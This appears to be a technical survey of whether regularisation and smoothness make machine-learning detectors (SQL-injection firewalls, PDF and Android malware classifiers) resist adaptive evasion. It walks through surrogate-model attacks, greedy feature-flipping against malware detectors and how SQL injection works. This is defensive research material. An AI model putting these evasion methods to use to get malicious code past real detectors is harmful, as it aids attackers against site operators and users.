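# Do regularisation and smoothness protect detectors against adaptive evasion?

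## What a smooth detector is, and what a guided attack does

In computer security, a detector is a classifier that scores how malicious each input looks and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Spam filters and malware scanners work this way, as do many web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and block suspected attacks. Engineers still write many detection rules by hand, but some detectors now learn from labelled examples of attacks and ordinary traffic. Attackers can rewrite a malicious input and send it again to try to get it past the detector, which security researchers call evasion.

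Regularisation and smoothness, which machine-learning practitioners already value for other reasons, looked like a defence against evasion. Regularisation keeps a model simple, so it copes better with inputs it wasn't trained on. Smoothness means that a small change to the input changes the score only a little. A detector with both properties often still catches an attack after random changes to it. But an attacker who can see the score, or has a copy of the detector, can choose changes deliberately, and it is much less clear how well the two properties protect against that.

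### From a query to a decision

A detector computes a list of numbers, called features, from each query or program, and its decision depends only on that list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the real objects the problem space and the lists of numbers the feature space. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) trains a firewall on 62 features, one for each hand-written rule that looks for a suspicious pattern in the request. A feature is 1 if its rule matches the request and 0 otherwise. For malicious PDF files, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) instead counts how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurs in the file.

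The simplest way to get from features to a score is a weighted sum:

g(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of features, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A feature with a positive weight counts as evidence of an attack, and one with a negative weight counts as evidence against one. The detector flags x if g(x) reaches the threshold. Neural networks pass the features through several layers of such sums and apply a nonlinear function after each, so their score can curve, but they compare it with a threshold in the same way.

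Several of the experiments concern SQL injection. Websites use the language SQL to query their databases, and an SQL injection is input that makes the database run part of it as a command. The textbook example is a login page that pastes the name and password a visitor types into a query for a user with that name and password. An attacker types a real user's name, then a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then the symbol that starts a comment in SQL. The database treats the rest of the query, including the password check, as a comment and ignores it, so the attacker is logged in. Programmers can prevent this by keeping typed text separate from the command, but many sites contain mistakes of this kind that nobody has found yet, which is largely why firewalls exist.

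The same SQL command can be written in many ways. For instance, the case of keywords and the text inside comments make no difference to the database. An attacker can therefore change the features a great deal without changing what the command does.

### Regularisation and the weight penalty

Training chooses the weights that make the fewest or mildest errors on the examples. A model with enough freedom will overfit, meaning that it also fits coincidences in those examples, such as a keyword that happened to appear in three harmless files, and then does worse on new inputs. Regularisation is any addition to training that favours simpler models, most commonly a penalty on large weights.

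The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, has the penalty built in. In its linear form it minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the penalty. The second charges for every example that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. C is the price of those errors relative to the price of large weights, so a *smaller* C means *stronger* regularisation, which is easy to read the wrong way round. In neural networks the same penalty usually goes by the name of weight decay, and there a larger number means stronger regularisation.

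In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) compared weakly and strongly regularised models. They trained linear SVMs with C = 100 (weak) and C = 0.01 (strong), and neural networks with weight decay of 0 (weak) and 0.01 (strong). They picked settings at which the two versions had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, so if resistance to attack differs within a pair, accuracy is unlikely to be the reason.

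### Two measures of smoothness

The input gradient ∇g(x) gives the direction in feature space in which the score rises fastest from a point x, and how fast it rises. An attacker who wants to lower the score moves in the opposite direction. A small change δ alters the score by roughly δ·∇g(x), so an attacker who can move a distance of at most ε can lower it by about ε‖∇g(x)‖. A small gradient therefore means little progress per step. For a linear score, the gradient is the weight vector w at every point, so a penalty on the weights is also a penalty on the slope. In a neural network, the gradient varies from point to point, and a penalty on the weights controls it less directly.

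The gradient describes one point at a time. The Lipschitz constant covers all of them: it is the smallest number L such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Suppose a malicious input scores 3 above the threshold and L is 0.5. Then no change of size less than 3 / 0.5 = 6 can bring the score below the threshold, whatever the attacker knows and however long they search. A small average gradient gives no such promise, because the score may be gentle at every point that someone measured and steep somewhere else.

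Neither number means much by itself. Halving all the weights, the constant b and the threshold also halves L, but the detector makes exactly the same decisions. An input's protection depends on the ratio of its margin (how far its score is from the threshold) to the slope, so a penalty that shrinks both in proportion gains nothing. Demontis and colleagues also caution that gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same type, so a linear SVM with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily the weaker of the two.

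### Why anyone expected this to help

An overfitted detector's score has dips between the training examples that don't reflect any real pattern. A malicious input that lands in one of these dips scores as benign. *WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on SQL injection firewalls, argues that regularisation smooths the score, which leaves fewer dips and forces the attacker to make larger changes.

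Demontis and colleagues trained a neural network to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. As they raised the weight decay, the average input gradient shrank, and so did the error rate under a gradient-based attack. But digits are a favourable case for smoothness, since the attacker could alter any pixel and the only limit was the total size of the change. Malware attacks face different limits, and the results there are less encouraging, as the PDF detector will show.

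### What the attacker knows and may change

An evaluation needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the attacker's goal is always to get a malicious input past the detector as benign.

Attackers vary more in what they know about the detector. An attacker with full access, including the weights, can compute the gradient directly. One who receives only the score can try a change and keep it if the score falls. One who learns only whether an input was blocked or passed can start from an input that passes and work back along the decision boundary towards the intended attack. Carlini and colleagues note that on images this last method often finds changes about as small as those found by the best full-access attacks, but needs many more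 queries.

An attacker with no access to the weights can also train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the detector, and attack that first. Biggio and colleagues gave their simulated attacker just 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the real detector had trained on, labelled by the real detector. Attacks built on the surrogate evaded the real detector only slightly less often than attacks built with full knowledge. Demontis and colleagues explained why this can succeed. For small changes, the share of a full-knowledge attack's effect that a surrogate attack achieves is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, so the two attacks are equally effective when the gradients point the same way.

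Carlini and colleagues follow a long-standing rule of cryptography, that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The only secrets allowed are those that the defender can easily replace and that queries cannot reveal.

Research on images usually limits the attacker to small changes, so that the picture still shows the same thing. For malware and SQL injection, the size of the change doesn't matter, but the attack must still work. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on any attack in the problem space: it can use only the available transformations, must preserve the object's function, should look plausible to a human inspector, and must survive routine clean-up such as the removal of code that never runs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so in practice "still works" means that the changed program passes the same tests as the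 original.

An attack that succeeds on lists of numbers has not yet produced a working program, and these constraints may prevent it from doing so. An attacker may calculate that switching off features 12 and 40 would defeat the detector, and then find that no working program has the resulting features. Or the code that alters feature 12 may also alter five others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Testing on features alone can also understate what an attacker can do, because a limit on feature changes may exclude large rewrites that a real attacker can make freely.

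### Random, guided and adaptive attacks

A random attack applies permitted changes without regard to the detector's response. A guided attack uses the detector's score, its gradient or a surrogate to search the same permitted changes for those that are worst for the detector. The difference matters because a random attack samples typical changes and can easily miss a rare fault. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs.

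An adaptive attack is a guided attack designed with knowledge of the defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires the attacker to build the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, and gives the attacker another turn if the defender then modifies it. A guided attack that is not adaptive can fail even when the detector can still be evaded. Some defences, for example, make the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary further away, which is called gradient masking. A standard gradient attack then stalls, although the same inputs still evade the detector, and an attacker who knows about the masking can switch to a surrogate or to queries.

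Defenders find it hard to attack their own work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports successful attacks on thirteen published defences whose creators had already attempted adaptive evaluations. Most of these defences were for images. The paper concludes that nobody had yet shown the underlying techniques to work, not that they are worthless.

Guided attacks also have a use in defence. Adversarial training means training on attack examples optimised against the model itself:

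minimise over w: Σ max over δ of ℓ(yᵢ, g(xᵢ + δ))

The inner step finds the permitted change δ that maximises the current model's loss ℓ, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Floris and colleagues distinguish training in feature space, which assumes the attacker can flip a certain number of features at will, from training in problem space, which rewrites real queries and trains on the results.

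### What a robustness figure has to include

A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags. Researchers usually set the threshold so that a fixed share of legitimate requests, such as 1%, trigger it, and then report the share of attacks caught. Floris and colleagues use 1%, and Biggio and colleagues use 0.5%. Even 1% is a lot for a busy site. A site that gets a million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.

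A figure measured under attack also needs the attack and its budget, which is the amount of change or the number of queries the attacker may make. In their test of the PDF detector, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add keywords to a malicious file but not remove any, since removal tends to break the file. They plotted the share of missed attacks against the number of additions, from 0 to 50. The result at zero is an ordinary accuracy test, which would not have revealed how easily the detector could be evaded. With 5 to 10 additions, the attacker evaded the linear SVM almost every time, whatever the value of C. The attack used a crude method, adding the keyword with the most weight towards "legitimate" until it reached the maximum count, then moving on to the next.

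Another reason Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against budget is that the curve tests the attack as well as the defence. Success should grow with the budget and eventually reach 100%, because an attacker free to change an image completely can always turn it into something else. If the curve levels off early, the most likely explanation is a faulty attack. A detection rate under attack is only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack may lower it.

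To test whether regularisation protects against a guided attacker, one can train the same kind of detector several times on the same features and data, varying only the strength of the regularisation. Each version's threshold is set to give the same false-alarm rate. Each version then faces a random attack and a guided attack that start from the same malicious inputs and have the same permitted changes and the same budget. The features have to stay fixed because they can produce resistance by themselves. Demetrio and colleagues credited regularisation, among other causes, when some of their firewalls withstood random rewriting, but those firewalls also computed different features from the ones that failed. If regularisation protects against a guided attacker, detection under the guided attack should improve as the penalty grows. If only the results under random attack improve, the detector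 has become better at handling accidental changes, and a guided attacker will get through about as often as before.

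## Random changes and worst-case changes to the same input

A detector can withstand nearly every random change of a given size and still fail against a much smaller change chosen to evade it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the decision boundary is flat enough, a random change that alters the classifier's decision must be about √d times as long as the smallest chosen change that does so, where d is the number of features.

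### The square root of d

For a linear score g(x) = w·x + b, the result takes a few lines. Let b absorb the threshold, so that the detector flags x when g(x) is above zero. The attacker wants to bring the score of a malicious input down to zero. The shortest way runs straight against the weights, and its length is

r = g(x) / ‖w‖

Now take a random direction v of length 1. A step of length t along v changes the score by t·(w·v), so it reaches the boundary when

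t = g(x) / |w·v| = r / |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between v and w. (Fawzi and colleagues let the step go either way along v, hence the absolute value.) The squared cosines between w and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. The average squared cosine is therefore 1/d, a typical cosine is about 1/√d, and a typical t is about √d·r.

Suppose d is 10,000 and the boundary is at distance 1. The best step has length 1. A random step of length 100 typically moves the input about 1 unit towards the boundary or away from it, and about one such step in six crosses. An attacker who can make 100 random tries can use shorter steps, because the best of 100 typically goes about 2.5 times as far towards the boundary as a typical one. Steps of length 40 then give roughly an even chance that at least one crosses. A million tries only reduce this length to about 21,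 and at length 10 a single try has about one chance in 10²³.

The gap is narrower when the detector has few features. The firewall that Floris and colleagues trained has 62, so √d is only about 8. This figure is a rough guide, since features that are either 0 or 1 can't change by an arbitrary amount in an arbitrary direction.

### Between random and worst-case

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can combine m random directions in any proportions and picks the best combination. They call this semi-random noise. The part of w that lies within those directions has length about √(m/d)·‖w‖, so the attacker needs a change of length about √(d/m)·r.

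In the example, an attacker who tries 100 random directions one at a time, without using what earlier tries revealed, needs steps of length 40 to expect a crossing. An attacker who sees the score can measure how much each of those directions moves it, then combine them in those proportions. This reduces the length needed to 10 with about the same number of queries. After 10,000 such measurements, the attacker knows the whole gradient and needs only length 1.

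Neural networks have curved boundaries, and by the time a long random step gets there, the boundary may have bent away. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature with balls that touch the boundary from one side without crossing it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest point. Their theorem requires

κ·r ≤ (0.2 / ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ depends on m and on how certain one wants to be. The geometry explains the m/d. A random step is almost entirely sideways, and over a sideways distance s a boundary with radius R bends by about s²/2R. For a single random direction s is √d·r, so the bend stays small compared with r only if R is much larger than d·r/2. In the example that means a radius well above 5,000 for a boundary at distance 1, which is very flat.

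Regularisation that flattens a detector's decision boundary brings the detector closer to the conditions under which random changes are certain to need a much larger size than worst-case changes to cross that boundary. A flatter boundary may also lie further from the input, which would help against both kinds of change. But the ratio between the two sizes stays near √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so a good result under random changes will greatly overstate the protection against worst-case changes.

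The predictions were accurate for image classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks, ranging from a small one for handwritten digits to VGG-19, a 19-layer network for photographs. On 1,000 images for each network, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, first over all pixels and then within random subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. The average ratio of the second change's size to the first's was always within 10% of √(d/m). They checked flatness only on two-dimensional slices of the boundary, by eye and by estimating their curvature, because the curvature of the whole boundary is hard to compute in so many dimensions.

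They also built a change only from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various places and sizes. It was invisible in the picture but still changed the network's answer to "pineapple". So confining an attacker to a narrow set of changes may not help much if the attacker can still choose among them.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a survey by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows slices through one network's decision boundary near a single image. The boundary is sharply curved in some slices and flat in one. In the slice along two random directions, the boundary is very far from the image.

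### When random noise does better than expected

The factor √d applies to noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, worked out the factor for other kinds of noise. They ask how large the noise must be to flip the decision with some small probability, such as 1.5%, and compare that with the size of the smallest change that flips it.

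If the limit applies to each feature separately, the factor is Σ|wᵢ| / ‖w‖, up to a constant. This is √d for a detector with equal weights on all d features, and 1 for a detector that uses a single feature, where random noise is about as dangerous as a worst-case change. For Gaussian noise, the factor depends on how much of the noise lies along w. It is √d if the noise is independent and of equal size in every feature, and close to 1 if nearly all the noise lies along w.

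A random test is therefore much more demanding when it changes the parts of the input that the detector uses. Random rewriting of SQL injections may be an example, since the rewriting rules target the syntax that firewalls inspect. A later section compares it with guided rewriting.

Franceschi and colleagues tested their estimates on a linear digit classifier and on VGG-19, and the estimates closely matched the results for every kind of uniform noise they tried. They also predicted how coarsely a photograph's pixel values could be rounded before its VGG-19 label changed. Most images kept their label when rounded to 3 bits, which visibly distorts the picture.

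### The scaling trap

The formula r = g(x)/‖w‖ also illustrates the earlier point that rescaling a detector changes its gradient but none of its decisions. Suppose w = (3, 4) and a malicious input scores 10. The gradient has length 5, so the boundary is 2 away. Halving w and b reduces the gradient's length to 2.5 and the score to 5, so the boundary is still 2 away. The detector is now twice as smooth as measured by its gradient, but every attack, random or guided, works exactly as before.

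Training can rescale the weights in this way without anyone doing it by hand. The error term of a support vector machine adds a loss for every example that scores less than 1 on the correct side, which normally stops the weights from shrinking. But if the penalty on large weights is so strong that every example falls short of 1, and the two classes have equally many examples, the solution is w = C·Σ yᵢxᵢ. Dividing C by ten then divides the weights by ten without changing their direction. Once the operator resets the threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, the detector makes the same decisions as before. Lowering C within that range therefore shrinks the gradient without changing the evasion rate.

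The right divisor also depends on what limits the attacker. According to Franceschi and colleagues, the distance is the margin divided by Σ|wᵢ| when the limit is on the change to each feature, and the margin divided by the largest |wᵢ| when the limit is on the total size of all changes. A penalty on ‖w‖ matches only a limit on straight-line distance.

### The case for testing with noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. They argue that robustness to noise and robustness to attack are two aspects of one problem, and that a classifier that makes mistakes on noisy versions of an input must also make mistakes on inputs close to the original.

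Again the linear case is short. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of an input at distance r from a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds r:

μ = Φ(−r/σ), and so r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the boundary at distance 0.23. In a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, noise at that level has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times as far.

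This formula is consistent with Fawzi and colleagues' result. The dimension d doesn't appear in it, but the length of the noise is about σ√d, so the square root reappears when noise is measured by its length. In the earlier example, noise of length 100 over 10,000 features has σ = 1, and the formula gives an error rate of 16%, or about one in six, as before.

Suppose a detector with 10,000 features survives 1,000 random changes at σ = 0.1, each with a length of about 10. These successes show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. Even for a perfectly flat boundary, that implies only that the boundary is at least 0.27 from the input, a much shorter distance than the length of the random changes. To learn more, the tester should raise the noise until the detector starts to fail, then calculate r from the failure rate at that noise level.

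By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of the noisy copies of an input (less than half) produce errors, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case in this respect because it reaches the limit exactly. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, and the original input may be nearer to an error or further from one.

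Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several image networks, some trained on noisy images or attack examples. Most test images fell near the predicted line, but individual predictions were less accurate. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest image that the network would mistake for a poodle, and a gradient attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

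Ford and colleagues also ran the noise test on several published image defences that had only masked the gradient, and none of them improved results in noise. A defence that actually moves a flat boundary farther away must also improve results in noise, so a defender can use the test to rule out some bad ideas before putting effort into building a guided attack.

Accuracy under random noise can also understate resistance to worst-case changes. One adversarially trained digit classifier resists small changes to every pixel, apparently because it rounds pixels to black or white, yet its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78%, against 97% for an ordinary network. This rounding makes the decision boundary far from flat, so the relation between noise accuracy and worst-case robustness fails. It could fail in the same way for detectors with 0-or-1 features or decision rules that switch abruptly.

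### Whether good generalisation brings robustness

Regularisation is mainly used to improve accuracy on new inputs, but that accuracy may not carry over to inputs under attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where it doesn't. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other d features are noisy, and each has a mean of ηy, where η is tiny, and a standard deviation of 1.

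With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average identifies the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.08 can move each feature's mean from 0.04 to −0.04. The features then look as if they came from the other class, and accuracy falls below 1%.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. With weights of 0.01 on every weak feature (so that ‖w‖ = 1), the average score is 4 on the correct side. Shifting each feature by 0.08 in a random direction changes the score by about 0.08, while an attacker who chooses the directions can change it by 8, 100 times as much (again a factor of √d).

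Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine with ‖w‖ fixed at 1 generalises almost perfectly, yet a guided attacker beats it nearly every time, even when it has unlimited training data. Adversarial training on the same data produces a model that relies on the one strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More generally, any classifier for these data with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack.

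Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attack in this example is unfair, because the shift makes the features more typical of the other class and so the "wrong" answer is arguably right. This objection is fair for pictures but carries less weight for malware, where the label depends on what the program does. A malicious program whose features all look harmless is still malicious, and the attacker's goal is to produce one.

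Stutz and colleagues compared attacks that may change an image only into another realistic image, such as the same letter with a different slant, with attacks that may change pixels freely. They kept the network the same and varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As ordinary test error fell, attacks with realistic images succeeded less often, but the success rate of free attacks barely changed. The free attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a generous limit that could have hidden a small improvement. However, the average size of the successful changes on photographs of faces led to the same conclusion.

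Good generalisation therefore protects against variations like those in the data, including the worst of them, but does little against inputs that the data would never contain. Many of the changes attackers make to a query or program probably produce such inputs. For example, few legitimate users or past attackers fill a database query with meaningless comments.

None of this makes accuracy and robustness incompatible in general. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest pair differs by 0.21 in some pixel value, while attacks in the literature usually change pixels by at most 0.031. If all malicious inputs are at least 2r away from all legitimate ones, a smooth and perfectly robust score exists:

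f(x) = (distance to nearest legitimate input − distance to nearest malicious input) / 2r

A malicious input scores at least 1. A step of length s changes each distance by at most s, so it changes the score by at most s/r. A step shorter than r therefore cannot bring the score to zero.

The formula requires the distance to every input that could occur, which nobody knows. Among methods that can be used in practice, Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and two related methods gave the smoothest scores near the data and the most robustness. However, the resulting networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for the two related methods and improved both their ordinary accuracy and their accuracy under attack. In these experiments, regularisation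 helped against guided attacks when added to training that already targeted them.

Security data may not have the separation that Yang and colleagues found in images. With 62 yes-or-no features, an attack and a legitimate request can easily trigger the same rules. The distance between them is then zero, so no score computed from those features can distinguish them.

### How large a smooth model must be

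Even where a smooth score exists, a model may be too small to represent one that also fits the training data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of features and p the number of parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, any model that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise allows has a Lipschitz constant of at least

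ε·√(nd/p)

where ε is how far the fit goes below the noise level. Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about nd, which is d times as many. With 10,000 examples and 62 features, that is 620,000 parameters instead of 10,000.

The bound applies only to models that fit the noise. A strongly regularised detector that accepts some training errors can be smooth with few parameters. The law gives a size that is necessary for smoothness but does not guarantee it, so training a large model may still produce a steep solution. The proof also assumes isoperimetry, roughly that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data, as happens with Gaussian data in high dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that more training data can make a smooth fit harder. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises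 that bound as a Lipschitz constant that grows at least as fast as n^(1/d) for general data of limited range, where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. With 62 features and a million examples, n^(1/d) is only about 1.25, so this matters mainly when there are very few features.

Recent work has mostly extended the law to more cases. *Does Order Matter* connects it to robustness on new inputs, and reports that Das and colleagues extended it from squared error to the losses that classifiers normally use. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes four further assumptions, including the independence of the training examples, which successive requests to a website would often violate. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that if a perturbation flips more than half of a model's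 decisions, raising the model's ordinary accuracy lowers its accuracy on perturbed inputs, because more of the flipped decisions were originally correct.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies classifiers built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so their output can't change by more than their input does. These classifiers are still hard to make robust on unseen inputs, which the paper attributes mainly to the limited amount of training data.

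## Penalising large weights in an Android malware detector

A theorem supports the belief that regularisation protects against attacks. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proved that training a support vector machine with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to training it without one on data that an adversary has altered in the worst possible way. But this adversary is much weaker than a real attacker. Researchers working on Android malware later chose a penalty to suit the attack. Their detector resisted evasion for longer when they altered lists of features, but did much less well when another group altered actual apps.

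### Dual norms

An attacker who can make any change up to a certain size will pick the one that moves the score most. How far that is depends on the measure of size. For each measure, the dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖\*, is the most that a change of size 1 can alter a linear score:

‖w‖\* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

A change of size c can alter the score by at most c times as much, or c‖w‖\*.

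If size means straight-line distance, the best change points along the weights, and the dual norm is their ordinary length ‖w‖. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker moves every feature by the full amount in whichever direction helps, and gains Σ|wᵢ|. If the limit applies to the total of all the changes, the attacker does best to spend everything on the feature with the largest weight, because

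w·δ ≤ Σ|wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ max|wᵢ| · Σ|δᵢ|

For w = (3, 4), the three dual norms are 5, 7 and 4. Dividing the margin by each of them gives the corresponding distance to the boundary, as in the previous section.

When features are 0 or 1, the total size of the changes is the number of features changed. This number is a natural thing to limit for malware if each change takes the attacker some work.

### Worst-case training data

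In the theorem, an adversary moves the training examples x₁, …, xₙ by δ₁, …, δₙ. The only restriction is that the sizes of all these moves add up to at most c. Training then looks for the weights that do best against the worst set of moves:

minimise over w and b: max over δ₁, …, δₙ of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ − δᵢ))

Xu and colleagues show that this is the same problem as

minimise over w and b: c‖w‖\* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

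The proof shows that, for any weights, the most the adversary can add to the total loss is exactly c‖w‖\*. Moving xᵢ by δᵢ changes its score by at most ‖δᵢ‖·‖w‖\*, so its loss rises by no more than that. Over all the examples, the rise is at most c‖w‖\*.

The adversary can reach this maximum only if some example's loss rises as soon as the example is moved. The theorem guarantees one by assuming that no flat boundary separates the two classes, so at least one training example is always on the wrong side. The adversary uses the whole budget on that example, and its loss rises by the full c‖w‖\*. If the classes were separable, every example might score well above 1 on the correct side. The adversary would then use part of the budget before causing any loss, and c‖w‖\* would only be an upper limit on the increase.

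The usual SVM penalises ½‖w‖² rather than c‖w‖, but the two give the same detector when c = ‖w‖/C, the value that makes the slopes of the two objectives equal at the solution. If C is 1 and the weights have length 10, the adversary's budget c is also 10. With 0-or-1 features, switching 100 features in one training example moves it a distance of 10, which uses the whole budget. Spread evenly over 30,000 examples, the same budget would move each by 1/3,000.

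Real attackers don't share a budget of changes, so if one malware author changes 15 features of an app, the next is still free to change 15 features of another. The theorem also covers only the total loss on the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular app that arrives later. That app may score barely above the threshold and need only one change to evade detection. Finally, a penalty on ‖w‖ matches only a limit on straight-line distance, and malware authors face a different limit.

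Xu and colleagues use the theorem mainly to explain why regularised SVMs cope well with noise and new data. They treat the test data as a slightly moved copy of the training data. As the amount of data grows, nearly every test example can be paired with its own nearby training example of the same class, so the moves are small and the penalty covers them. This reasoning does not extend to an attacker, who has no reason to stay close to the training data.

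### A separate budget for each example

Now suppose that the adversary can move every example by up to ε, regardless of what happens to the others. The training problem becomes

minimise over w and b: Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖\*)

The penalty is now inside each example's loss. This is adversarial training for a linear model, and it doesn't require a search for the worst change because the dual norm gives the effect of that change.

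An example incurs no loss only if it scores at least 1 + ε‖w‖\* on the correct side, which puts it more than ε from the boundary. The penalties add up to 2,000·ε‖w‖\* if 2,000 examples score below this threshold, and to zero if none do. With a shared budget, the penalty is c‖w‖\* in both cases.

Separate budgets describe evasion better than a shared one, because each attacker pushes their own app in its worst direction. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic, because covering every move that a shared budget of c allows would require a budget of c for each of the n examples, or n·c in total. Their objection is fair for noise, which is unlikely to push every example in its worst direction at once. Even with separate budgets, the formula protects only the training examples, and a new app may still be close to the boundary.

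### Capping each weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, designed a penalty to counter attackers who change only a few features. They worked with Drebin, a detector that reads an Android app's code and manifest without running the app. The manifest is a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a particular string, such as the permission to send text messages, a call to a function that reads the phone's ID, or a specific web address. A linear SVM computes the app's score from these features.

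When an attacker can change only a limited number of features, the dual norm is the largest weight, and a penalty on the length ‖w‖ limits it only loosely. A weight vector with a single weight of 5 has the same length as one with 25 weights of 1, but an attacker can lower the score by 5 points with one change to the first and needs five changes for the second. Demontis and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary SVM objective, including its penalty, and added lower and upper limits on every weight to create Sec-SVM.

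If no weight is larger than 0.5 in either direction, K changes can lower the score by at most 0.5·K.

Small weights would not help if the scores shrank in proportion, but the SVM's loss still pushes malicious apps towards a score of at least 1. With capped weights, an app can reach that score only if many features contribute to it, so the detector cannot rely on a few decisive ones.

The dataset contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Demontis and colleagues averaged their results over ten random splits, with 30,000 training apps in each. The apps had more than a million features, and they kept the 10,000 that best distinguished the two classes. They set C to 1 for every detector. To choose the caps, they simulated attacks on held-out data and looked for settings that improved resistance without much loss of ordinary detection.

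Penalising large weights only slightly reduced detection of unmodified malware. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best detector caught more than 96% of the malware. It was an ensemble that averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM each caught slightly less.

The simulated attacker knew all the weights and worked down from the largest. It added missing features that counted as evidence of a benign app and removed existing ones that counted as evidence of malware, except in the manifest, since an app needs its permissions. For a linear detector with 0-or-1 features, no other method does better with the same number of changes. The results therefore don't depend on how good the attack was, which is a constant worry with neural networks.

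The ordinary SVM caught only 60% of the malware after 2 changes per app, while Sec-SVM fell to that level after 15. Demontis and colleagues call this about a tenfold improvement, though the ratio of 15 to 2 is 7.5.

Averaged over the runs, the largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If a malicious app scored 5 above the threshold in both, and every change lowered the score by the maximum amount, the attacker would need 5 / 2.5 = 2 changes against the ordinary SVM and 5 / 0.5 = 10 against Sec-SVM. Most changes lower the score by less than the maximum, especially in the ordinary SVM, where only a few weights are that large. The same app may also get different scores from the two detectors. For both reasons, the real ratio between the numbers of changes needed may differ from five.

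Demontis and colleagues also tested changes made without regard to the detector. They used DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from copying, on about 1,500 malicious apps in seven ways, which gave some 10,500 scrambled versions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection never fell below 90%, even for the ordinary SVM. By contrast, two well-chosen changes cut the same kind of detector's detections by more than a third. Scrambling had less effect partly because DexGuard leaves the names of system functions and most of the manifest unchanged, and Drebin takes much of its evidence from these.

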